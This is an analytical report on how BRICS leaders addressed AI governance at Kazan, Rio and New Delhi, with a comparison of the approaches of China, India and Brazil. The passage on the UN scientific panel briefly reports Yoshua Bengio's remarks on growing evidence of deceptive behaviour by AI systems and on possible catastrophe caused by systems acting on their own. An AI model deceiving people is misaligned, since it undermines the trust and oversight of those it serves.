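# BRICS statements on AI governance and the differences among its members

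## What is BRICS, and what did its leaders say about AI at Kazan in 2024?

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies whose leaders meet once a year and publish joint declarations on world affairs. Brazil, Russia, India and China started it, South Africa joined later and added the "S", and the official list now has eleven members. At their three most recent summits, the leaders also took positions on AI governance, the rules and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. They gave the subject a few paragraphs in the *Kazan Declaration* (2024), issued a separate statement on it in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, and returned to it in the BRICS New Delhi Declaration of September 2026. The members have unequal stakes in the technology because Chinese companies build some of the strongest models in the world, while most other members mainly buy or adapt what others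 have built. Every member has to accept a joint text before it is published, and this requirement strongly influences what the texts contain.

### Members and partners

Jim O'Neill, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, coined "BRIC" in 2001 in a research paper on the growth potential of four countries. Their governments formed a bloc in 2009, and South Africa joined in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia in 2025. *Factbox-The evolution of BRICS and its challenges today* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the members have more than 40% of the world's population and almost a quarter of its economy. Reuters describes the group's purpose as challenging an order that the United States and its allies dominate. Not every member would describe it that way. The India Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, writes that BRICS made clear it was not targeting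 any country or group.

Saudi Arabia's membership is in doubt. BRICS leaders invited it in August 2023 along with five other countries, one of which, Argentina, declined. On BRICS's own page of frequently asked questions, the Brazilian chair of 2025 wrote of "ten countries" but named eleven, including Saudi Arabia. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) also counts eleven. But according to Reuters, the kingdom has never formally accepted. When its foreign minister went to the New Delhi summit in September 2026, the Saudi Press Agency wrote that he was taking part for "an invited country", in a dispatch carried by Alyaum as *نيابة عن ولي العهد.. وزير الخارجية يصل الهند لترؤس وفد المملكة* (2026). Ten states have therefore actually joined, although the chair's list has eleven.

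At Kazan the leaders also created a second-tier status, BRICS partner country. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Uzbekistan took up the status in January 2025. Vietnam followed later that year, bringing the total to the ten reported in NDTV's *India Launches Website, Theme Logo For BRICS Presidency 2026* (2026). Partners attend sessions of the summit and of the foreign ministers' meetings and may endorse the declarations, but only members take part in the consensus that produces them.

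### How BRICS agrees on a text

The group has no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat. Its one well-established institution is the New Development Bank, which has approved 139 projects worth nearly $43 billion. The bank has no part in writing declarations, which is the chair's job. The chair passes to another member each January. Russia held it in 2024, Brazil in 2025 and India in 2026.

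The chair organises the year's meetings and drafts the texts. Each member has a sherpa, a senior official who negotiates for the leader. The sherpas collect input from their ministries and guide the drafts up to the leaders, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2025). Any government can reject a sentence at any point, and the others must then reword it, drop it or go without a text. Members also settle the agenda by consensus, the India Foundation notes, so in principle one government can keep a subject from being discussed.

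Members do use this power. *BRICS Members Block Venezuela as Thirty Nations Wait at the Door* (Santos, 2026) gives Venezuela's failed bid for entry as an example. The foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in April 2025, although the leaders agreed on one in July (*BRICS agree to joint statement ahead of Rio leaders summit*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). In 2026 the war in Iran divided Iran from the Gulf members, and a BRICS meeting ended with a statement from the chair instead of a joint one, according to The Secretariat, an Indian news site.

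A declaration that gets through all this binds nobody in law. Ignatov, Popova and colleagues (2025), in *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report*, write that only peer pressure stands behind such commitments. (RANEPA is the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, a state academy in Moscow.)

Together these rules favour loose wording. If the chair's draft said that members would license AI models above a certain size, at least one government would probably object, and one objection is enough to block the text. A sentence in favour of "human-centred" AI gives no government a reason to object, because each can read it as a description of its own policy, and BRICS has no court or secretariat that could later rule on the meaning. The clearest example of such wording in the Kazan Declaration is about the war in Ukraine. In paragraph 36 the leaders,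 with Russia in the chair, "recall national positions concerning the situation in and around Ukraine", which every government could sign without changing its position.

### AI in BRICS texts before Kazan

Ignatov and colleagues date the first appearance of AI in a BRICS declaration to the Xiamen summit of 2017. It was listed between nanotechnology and 5G among technologies for joint research. The Moscow declaration of 2020 included a passage on building intelligence into industrial processes to make manufacturers more efficient. Members first addressed AI governance at Beijing in 2022, when they promised a comparative study that would lead towards a common approach to the ethical and responsible use of AI. That promise was quite ambitious on paper, and more definite than anything on AI in the Kazan text two years later.

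In 2023 BRICS announced an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint research body on communications technology with branches in the member countries. The institute has three other study groups, on next-generation communications, the industrial internet and electromagnetic radiation. The AI group was slow to start, and in September 2024 the members were still discussing draft terms of reference for all four groups.

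That detail comes from BRICS's communications ministers (2024), who met at Innopolis, in the same Russian region as Kazan, on 27 September, less than a month before the summit. Their declaration has thirteen paragraphs on AI, far more than the leaders' text. The ministers wrote that all countries have a right to develop and use AI "on an equal basis" and called for helping developing countries build their capacity. They "note" a Russian plan for an alliance of AI companies, a Chinese plan for an AI development and cooperation centre, and Russia's AI Code of Ethics. In diplomatic usage, noting an initiative records that it exists without approving it, so other members could let the text mention the Russian and Chinese projects without committing to support them.

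The ministers' worries include privacy, information manipulation, algorithmic bias, unemployment, the "effects of autonomy" and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control.

### The AI paragraphs of the Kazan Declaration

The leaders' declaration of 23 October 2024 has 134 paragraphs, three of which mention AI (71, 77 and 78). Paragraph 79 covers the Institute of Future Networks and its study groups but does not use the term.

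| Paragraph | Operative words | Addressed to | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | "call for the design of a fair and equitable global framework" for data governance | All states | Demand |
| 77 | "encourage policy exchanges and dialogues on Artificial Intelligence" | BRICS members | Encouragement |
| 78 | "encourage more international discussions" | All states | Encouragement |
| 78 | "support the United Nations to play an important role in global AI governance" | United Nations | Support |
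| 78 | "welcome" General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building | United Nations | Support |
| 78 | "look forward to BRICS cooperation to help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" | BRICS members | Closest to a pledge |
| 78 | "encourage consultations on AI topic", including through the AI study group | BRICS members and the study group | Encouragement |
| 79 | "encourage the study groups to start working" | Institute of Future Networks | Encouragement |

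The leaders' sentences on AI assign no work, set no date and provide no money, so they are not commitments in the ordinary sense. The closest they come to a promise is that the leaders look forward to cooperation with developing countries. In paragraph 67, by contrast, the leaders "task" their finance ministers and central bank governors with further work on local currencies and payment systems, and tell them to report back by the next presidency. The ministers had urged the AI study groups to start work "immediately", but the leaders weakened this by leaving that word out.

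The leaders support "an important role" for the United Nations in AI governance. They use stronger words elsewhere. In paragraph 54 they underscore its "leading role" in dialogue on the security of digital technologies, and in paragraph 93 they support the "central coordinating role" of the World Health Organization in the fight against epidemics. Diplomats tend to haggle over such words, and "important" leaves more room for other venues than "leading" or "central" would. But the leaders may simply have thought it too early to say more, because the UN's work on AI was new. At Kazan they named no UN body to write rules for AI and did not ask for a treaty. The resolution they welcomed, which China had proposed and the General Assembly adopted by consensus, is about helping countries build capacity.

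Paragraph 77 covers governance in the most detail. It encourages dialogues "with a view to establishing an effective global governance framework, based on broad consensus". Governments can read that phrase as either a treaty or a set of voluntary principles, depending on whether they want binding rules. The framework is meant to boost national economies and reduce the risks of "malicious use, misinformation, privacy leakage, prejudice and discrimination". This list omits unemployment, autonomy and the singularity, which were all on the ministers' list a month earlier. The declaration does not mention AI in weapons.

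The same paragraph also discusses securing the "national segments of the Internet" with respect for each country's own laws on internet use. This is the language of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to set its own rules for data, networks and AI on its territory and to build its own capacity. The passage comes one sentence before the call for a global framework. The leaders did not explain how the two fit together, though a loose enough framework would be compatible with almost any national law.

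The sharpest demand is in paragraph 71, which is about data and mentions AI only as an example of a technology from which developing countries should benefit. The leaders want global rules on how data is collected, stored, used and moved across borders, and they want the "monetary and non-monetary benefits" shared with developing countries. They do not say who would pay, but the demand implies a transfer from the countries and companies that profit from data to those that mostly supply it. The passages on AI itself do not make clear who would give and who would receive.

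### The RANEPA compliance score

Ignatov and colleagues counted 250 commitments from Kazan and chose eight to score, partly for relevance and partly because a member could be expected to act on them within a year. One of the eight was the sentence in paragraph 77 that encourages policy exchanges on AI, so they treated "encourage" as a commitment.

Under their method, each member scores −1 for failing to comply, 0 for partial compliance and +1 for full compliance. The average score *S* is converted to a percentage with the formula *P* = 50 × (*S* + 1), so 0 counts as 50%. All nine countries assessed scored +1 on AI, or 100%. Saudi Arabia is not among the nine, so the Russian academy evidently did not count it as a member. The average for all eight Kazan commitments was 83%, and BRICS commitments on digital matters had averaged 76% between 2011 and 2023.

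To earn the +1, a member had to do three things between 25 October 2024 and 21 May 2025:

- promote dialogue on AI with officials of other BRICS states;
- act against at least one of the risks that paragraph 77 lists;
- use AI for development, for which domestic programmes also counted.

Missing any one of them should have meant a score of 0. The leaders had defined none of their terms, so the analysts took a definition of "artificial intelligence" from Britannica and one of "human-centred" from an IBM web page.

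The country entries contain less evidence than a reader would expect from the perfect score. The report cites a single BRICS meeting on industrial cooperation, on 21 March 2025, as proof of dialogue for Brazil, Russia, India and China. India's other two items are a planned AI training centre in the state of Haryana and an agreement with Indonesia to cooperate on technology. Russia's are free courses for school pupils and grants for AI research centres. Nothing in either entry deals with misuse, misinformation, privacy or discrimination, so India and Russia seem to have complied only partially under the report's own guidelines. China's entry is somewhat better because it includes a Politburo session at which Xi Jinping called for AI laws and early warning of risks.

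The scores also raise a question of independence, because RANEPA, which assigned them, belongs to the Russian state, which hosted the summit, and Russia shares first place with China in the overall table, at 94%. RANEPA did this work jointly with a research group at the University of Toronto until the 2023 cycle, and the two now publish separately. The scoring method is older and comes from the monitoring of G7 summits.

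Even a fair score on this scale would show only that governments acted in line with the text, not that the text led them to act. Brazil has the strongest entry of the four because its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with strict rules for high-risk AI systems. But the Senate was already considering that bill, No. 2338 of 2023, well before the Kazan summit.

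## What does the 2025 Rio statement on AI ask for, and what does it leave out?

On 6 July 2025, less than nine months after the Kazan summit, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Rio AI statement has a short preamble and 21 titled paragraphs in five parts. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reported for Brazil's public news agency that it was the first of three single-topic documents scheduled for the summit.

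The leaders also adopted a general declaration, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), which covers AI in one paragraph, number 16. That paragraph condenses the preamble of the AI statement, with small changes of wording. The AI statement calls for governance that meets the needs of all countries, "especially" those of the Global South, a loose name for developing and emerging countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The declaration uses "including" instead. The AI statement describes the future AI should lead to as "more equitable", while the declaration describes it as "more prosperous". The declaration's wording is blander in both cases, but the differences probably matter little.

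In paragraph 3 of the declaration, the members' leaders welcome all ten partner countries by name. But they issued the AI statement only in their own name, and it contains no endorsement by the partners.

### The United Nations and national sovereignty

At Kazan the leaders had supported "an important role" for the United Nations. In Rio they went further and called for AI governance with the UN "at its core". They also wrote that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication of global efforts "at all costs", the strongest language in the document. Their reason is that a growing number of separate initiatives may worsen existing inequalities between countries and widen a "legitimacy gap". They don't explain how, but they probably mean that a small country has no seat in clubs such as the G7 and too few diplomats to follow a dozen parallel processes, while it has the same vote as any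 other country in the UN General Assembly.

The same paragraph softens "at all costs" by recognising "the complementary roles of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks", a description that could cover almost any forum outside the UN. China could therefore sign the text and, a year later, help found WAICO, a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, without obviously contradicting it.

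The leaders give states the "fundamental and leading role" in governing AI, while companies, researchers and civil society contribute within their own responsibilities. They also uphold digital sovereignty, writing that every country has the right to make its own rules for AI, build its own research capacity and pursue "technological autonomy".

### Markets, data and access

The leaders' other main demand is access to AI. They say all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of development. They want international cooperation to open up "AI technology and critical components", remove barriers to finance for research, and build skills, above all in low- and middle-income countries.

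They do not define "critical components". The phrase most naturally refers to advanced chips, which are needed to train or run large models at scale. The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and Russia and Iran were under much wider sanctions. The AI statement does not mention chips, export controls or the United States. The leaders do warn against "barriers to global AI development and supply chains", and in paragraph 14 of the BRICS declaration they condemn unilateral sanctions that are contrary to international law, partly because these deepen "the digital divide". Together, these passages look like a complaint about export controls. But the sentence on components would also make sense if the only barrier were price, so a member that buys American chips freely could sign it without accusing the United States of anything.

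Other groupings have been more direct. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, through which China offers help to other developing countries. The UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*, records that Zambia's ambassador strongly urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that violate international law, immediately after a call to protect supply chains.

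The leaders ask for open-source AI as the other route to access. These are models that others may download, run and adapt, although developers often release only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A country that uses such a model avoids the cost of training one from scratch, and its researchers can inspect it. The country still has to pay for the hardware to run it, so the demand for open models does not replace the demand for components. The leaders also ask that technical standards not become a barrier to smaller companies and developing economies.

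The leaders want developing countries to have "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure access" to good datasets, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. Their language on copyright is stricter. Protection against "unauthorized AI use" of works "must be in place", to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and to allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms". A newspaper or musician whose work trains a model would presumably be paid under such a mechanism. The leaders do not say who would pay, at what rate, or whether a company needs permission before training or only has to pay afterwards, and national laws differ on these points. The same paragraph calls for balance with the public interest and the international transfer of technology, so a government with looser copyright rules can find support in it too.

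### How two opposite wishes fit into one text

In the part on sovereignty, the BRICS leaders support the right of all countries "to establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions". In the next paragraph, which opens the part on markets, they underline "the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation". If all members use their right, one might require a licence for large models, another only a label on generated images, and a third might ban certain uses. A company that sells the same product in all of these countries would then have to follow different rules in each, which is what regulatory fragmentation ordinarily means.

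The wording avoids a direct conflict between national regulation and the wish for less fragmentation. The paragraph on markets begins by placing the rights and duties of states, companies and users "under domestic legal frameworks and regulations", so the wish for less fragmentation does not override national law. The leaders also only underline the importance of reducing fragmentation and do not promise to do it. In the preamble, they offer one possible way to reconcile the two aims by calling for "interoperable standards and protocols". Rules could then differ as long as a test or certificate from one country also counted in another. The leaders want public bodies, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies to help write such standards, but they name no particular standard.

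Short qualifiers also reduce what the statement asks of the governments that sign it, and they are easy to agree on in negotiation. The leaders encourage open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities". A government that keeps some models closed for security reasons would have reason to object without that phrase, which limits its promise to what its policy already does. Close variants appear in the paragraphs on AI for development, the environment and safety.

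### Work, the environment and trust

In the part on equity, the leaders return to unemployment, which they had left out at Kazan. They mention job displacement, work intensity and threats to "workers' dignity", and call it "imperative" to safeguard workers' rights, but they do not name a right or labour standard that AI might breach.

The leaders call environmental sustainability "a prerequisite". They say AI should help cut emissions, in line with national priorities, and its developers and users should minimise the energy, water and materials it consumes. The sentence on AI's own consumption isn't qualified by national priorities, which makes it firmer than the sentences around it, but it includes no figure and no duty to report. On education, the leaders worry that relying too much on AI may affect "cognition" and decision-making, and they want to teach people to judge AI-generated content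 for themselves.

On ethics and trust, the leaders reaffirm UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary text, and call for independent audits against discriminatory bias. They also say humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight". To counter disinformation, a paragraph titled "Stick to the Facts" proposes tools to flag false content quickly, more media education, and "clear ethical guidelines and regulations". It lists "incitement of social unrest" among the dangers of realistic fakes but does not say who decides what is false. Governments with very different press laws could therefore agree to it, and one inclined to censorship could cite it as justification.

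The final part, "The Road Ahead", opens with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The leaders want research on it to proceed ethically and to speed up economic growth. They warn that AGI could deepen inequality and create new technological dependence if it is "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". Apart from a general sentence on human oversight, they do not address the possibility that people might lose control of such a system, which their ministers had raised in 2024.

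In the preamble, the leaders limit their guidelines "strictly" to the "non-military domain", so the statement doesn't cover autonomous weapons or battlefield targeting. The UN's talks have the same limit. Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out the difficulty with it when he opened the Geneva meeting, saying that the same models and chips "have moved into the battlefields".

### What the leaders left out

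Several things that would turn the guidelines into a programme are missing.

- The leaders take on no binding duties, and most of their verbs are "should", "encourage" and "seek to".
- They commit no money. They suggest that multilateral development banks help to close gaps in infrastructure, but do not mention BRICS's own New Development Bank.
- They set no deadlines, not even for a review of the guidelines.
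- They give no BRICS body the job of carrying the text out. Even the AI study group, which the Kazan Declaration at least mentioned, is absent.
- They set no threshold of computing power or capability above which a model would need extra scrutiny, and they ask for no tests of dangerous abilities before release.

At the New Delhi summit in September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa tried to fill some of these gaps by proposing that BRICS establish a mechanism for the "independent scientific evaluation of AI". Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it backed by mandatory reporting of serious incidents and by safeguards that grow stronger as models become more capable. He also asked for principles of human control and for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. The Rio leaders had also called for human oversight,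 but not for incident reports or safeguards tied to a model's capability.

A critic could fairly object that a list of good intentions changes nothing if nobody is responsible for it. At the Geneva meeting, Algeria's telecommunications minister made the same complaint about international AI efforts in general, saying that principles are necessary but "without mechanism and measurable progress, they are not sufficient."

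One defence of the statement is that the leaders never meant to write a programme, and that money and deadlines were matters for the UN. The leaders called their text a set of guidelines to support "a constructive debate", invited contributions from other developing countries and said they were open to revising it. The timing supports this defence, because the terms of two new UN bodies on AI were not yet settled in July 2025 and a shared position could have been useful in the talks. The defence seems reasonable, but it makes the value of the guidelines depend on whether the members then used them at the UN.

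### The promise to work together at the UN

In their most concrete promise, the leaders write that BRICS countries "will seek to adopt a common, proactive position" and will step up efforts to get the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue running. The Panel consists of experts who assess the evidence on AI. In the Dialogue, governments discuss governance, and companies, researchers and civil society take part. The leaders also promise to coordinate in promoting their shared approaches "across relevant international fora".

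UN members had committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The General Assembly adopted their terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the Rio summit. The Panel has 40 members serving three-year terms and must publish a report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

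On 26 September 2025, the BRICS foreign ministers met in New York and issued a joint statement reaffirming their commitment to implementing the Rio AI statement. In it, they also called for globally representative governance of AI under the United Nations, as SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports.

The United States requested a vote on the Panel's appointment, and its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No BRICS member did either, and Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) lists China and Russia among the supporters. Other members may not have voted, since 72 of the UN's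 193 states cast no vote.

The debate offers less evidence that BRICS acted as a bloc. The UN press service's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records statements by Uruguay for the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, and by Cyprus for the European Union, but none for BRICS. China and Iran spoke for themselves. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice. Both requests fit the Rio text.

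BRICS countries are well represented among the experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists nominees from Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Members from China, Egypt and India presented findings in Geneva. Ukraine's representative said his country abstained because the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

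In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, the Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as Tanner and colleagues note. This supports the BRICS case for wider access, but it is also awkward for BRICS because China, a member, is among the "few actors" that hold most of the capacity.

Other findings concern dangers that the Rio text barely addresses. The Panel warned that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-chairs, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a release in which he said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause a catastrophe, either on their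 own or when used by people who mean harm. The Rio leaders had addressed malicious use but not harm that a system might cause on its own. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's work.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was the place for BRICS to present any common position it had. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

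On the first day, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and Zambia for the Group of Friends, but no one spoke for BRICS in the government speeches. China's industry minister called the UN "the primary channel" for AI governance and praised open-source models. Both positions are close to the Rio text, but he presented them as Chinese initiatives. The ministers of Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is in doubt, and the United Arab Emirates also spoke only for their own countries. Indonesia's minister did the same on the second day. She asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" and summed up her position as "capacity before compliance", according to the UN transcript *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. None of the four ministers mentioned BRICS or its AI statement, though the members may still have coordinated in private or submitted something in writing.

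BRICS may have given no separate speech because it would have added little. Every BRICS member except Russia belongs to the Group of 77 or, like China, works with it, and the group's position covers most of what the Rio leaders wanted. In its Geneva statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" and asked for technology transfer, fair access to data and respect for national sovereignty. It also went beyond the Rio text by asking governments to put voluntary financing for AI capacity-building into operation. The BRICS members may also have been unable to agree on a speech. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) recounts that the Iran war had kept their foreign ministers from issuing a joint statement seven weeks earlier.

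The Rio priorities still did well in Geneva. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because governments in general already favoured capacity-building, the result is hard to attribute to BRICS in particular. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the only further session the General Assembly has authorised so far.

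## What do China, India and Brazil each want?

China, India and Brazil accepted the same AI texts at Kazan and Rio, but each wants something different from AI governance. BRICS doesn't publish its drafts, so outsiders can only infer which country pushed for a clause, either from similar wording in that country's own documents or from its obvious interest in the clause.

Official accounts of the Rio AI statement give a first hint of what Brazil and India want. D'Auria, writing for the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency, stressed fair and inclusive access to AI. New India Samachar (2025) said AI development should follow each country's own rules and the UN Charter.

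### China: open models and an end to technology curbs

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed barriers and disruption to the global AI supply chain, which it blamed on technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The Rio leaders' warning against "barriers to global AI development and supply chains" uses much of the same vocabulary without naming those causes. China is probably the main source of that clause, although Russia and Iran had the same interest in it.

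China published a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, twenty days after the Rio statement. In it, China describes the UN as the main channel for AI governance and calls for cross-border open-source communities, common technical standards and help for developing countries. These positions closely match the Rio statement, but because the plan came second, China may have either shaped the statement or borrowed from it later.

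China presents open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, a summary of a Japan Times report. China also criticises countries that use blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs. Its offer has practical appeal because a government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't depend on an American company that could raise its prices or withdraw the service. China can benefit commercially, since a ministry or start-up that builds on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese cloud services and chips to run it.

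China has also created an institution for this work, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center. President Xi Jinping told the other leaders at Kazan that China had recently set it up. A month earlier, the BRICS communications ministers had only "noted" the plan. Because China founded and runs the centre, it can offer courses and joint projects under the BRICS name without waiting for ten other governments to agree.

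At home, China regulates AI through binding rules for particular services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content. The Rio clauses on each country's right to make its own rules suit a government with such controls, but they also suit most other members.

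China's enthusiasm for open models may have limits. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, reported that the government was considering restrictions on Chinese models while Xi was promoting them abroad. According to the Japan Times summary, official commentary also indicated that China should restrict access to its models' most powerful features. China could hold back its strongest models without breaking the Rio promise on open-source AI, because that promise is subject to national policy.

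### India: development first, and no single supplier

India wants to apply AI cheaply and widely in farming, health care and education. Its slogan has been "AI for all" since 2018, when the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, used it for a national strategy. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion, which subsidises computing time for researchers and start-ups. The mission chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a large model in India.

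India's model for spreading technology is its digital public infrastructure, a set of shared systems on which government offices and private companies can build services. It includes the digital identity system Aadhaar and the payment network UPI. India has signed cooperation agreements on this infrastructure with 24 countries, according to IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026), which summarises an article by Tuhu Nugraha in Modern Diplomacy. The Indian government says it aims to cooperate on design principles more than to export finished products. A partner country can then run the system itself and choose its own suppliers.

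India's government has been reluctant to pass an AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". India does have some binding rules, and in February 2026 it added a duty to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Prime Minister Narendra Modi took the same position at the BRICS summit in Rio, where he asked the group to give innovation as much importance as governance concerns, according to narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi participates in the 17th BRICS Summit*. The Rio qualifiers about national law and national priorities protect this approach, but nothing on record shows that India proposed them.

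India's own forum was the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, which the hosts called "chakras" (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that the declaration also affirms respect for national sovereignty and has been endorsed by 91 countries and international organisations. Just after the summit, Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 countries. Winning endorsements from both the United States and China was an achievement for India, but a text both could accept was unlikely to commit either to much.

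India is wary of Chinese technology. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops on the disputed border. In early 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. But at almost the same time, the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

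These decisions can be reconciled because text that an official types into a foreign company's app goes to that company, while text stays in India when an Indian institution runs downloaded weights on an Indian server. Open models therefore let India avoid sending text to a foreign company. But India would still rely on the Chinese developer for the next version, and that developer could decide not to release it.

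### Brazil: rules for companies and pay for authors

In Rio, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not become a privilege of the few or a tool of manipulation in the hands of billionaires. He was objecting to private power as well as inequality between countries, and his remark resembles the Rio leaders' warning about advanced AI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". Brazil is a plausible source of that wording because it chaired the summit and was responsible for the drafts. China and India could easily accept the warning, because most readers would think first of American companies.

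Brazil's national AI plan, announced in July 2024, provides about 23 billion reais (then roughly $4 billion) over four years for projects such as a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. The larger project is a general AI law, bill No. 2338, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024. The bill sorts systems by risk, prohibits some uses and puts extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to 2% of revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

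The Senate has passed the bill, but it is not yet law. A special committee in the Chamber of Deputies held hearings on it in 2025 but ended the year without voting. If the deputies change the text, it has to go back to the Senate before the president can sign it.

The Senate's version also covers authors whose work trains AI. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, authors could forbid the use, and a company that trained a commercial system on their works would have to pay them. Seven months after that vote, the Rio leaders asked for "fair remuneration mechanisms". This looks like the most convincing link between a national policy and a BRICS clause, since Brazil had the policy and led the drafting as chair, but it is still an inference.

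India has since moved towards payment too. In December 2025 a committee set up by its commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence, under which AI companies could train on any work to which they have lawful access and would pay royalties, but authors could not refuse. Brazil's senators would let authors refuse. The Rio wording is loose enough to allow both approaches.

### Four points of comparison

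| | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Binding rules for particular AI services | Existing laws, a labelling duty and voluntary guidelines | General AI bill passed by the Senate in 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies |
| Open models | Supplies and promotes them, while considering limits on the strongest | Uses them, but wants domestic models and a choice of suppliers | Wants access and models of its own in Portuguese |
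| Role of the United Nations | Main channel, alongside the Chinese-led WAICO | An equal part in writing rules, alongside summits of its own | Governance by governments, with a seat for every state |
| Autonomous weapons, UN vote of December 2023 | Abstained | Voted against | Voted in favour |

China, India and Brazil disagree less about the United Nations than the table may suggest. All three accepted the Rio demand for governance with the UN "at its core", and both China and India treat their own initiatives as additions to the UN's work. Brazil has less of an alternative to offer, which may be one reason Lula asked the General Assembly in 2024 for AI governance in which all states have a seat.

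The three countries differ most sharply over weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In resolution 78/241 of 22 December 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on such weapons and write a report. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Although it banned nothing, Brazil voted for it, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against.

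Brazil wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it joined more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states in calling for one at a conference in Costa Rica. India argues that the subject belongs in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so India could block a treaty there, but a majority could outvote it in the General Assembly.

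China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper described the unacceptable kind as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human intervention, impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China would give up little by accepting a ban limited to such weapons.

These positions are so far apart that a BRICS text on military AI would have been very hard to write. That probably helps explain why the leaders in Rio limited their guidelines to civilian uses, though they gave no reason.

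### The New Delhi summit of September 2026

As chair, India had control of the drafts when the leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. Its influence was already visible in the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* that it issued after the foreign ministers' meeting in May. Paragraph 49, on AI, lists the aims of international cooperation:

- "accessibility of AI resources", along with safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability;
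- energy efficiency;
- "AI Science and Innovation";
- trustworthy technologies;
- "economic growth and social good";
- "mitigating potential risks".

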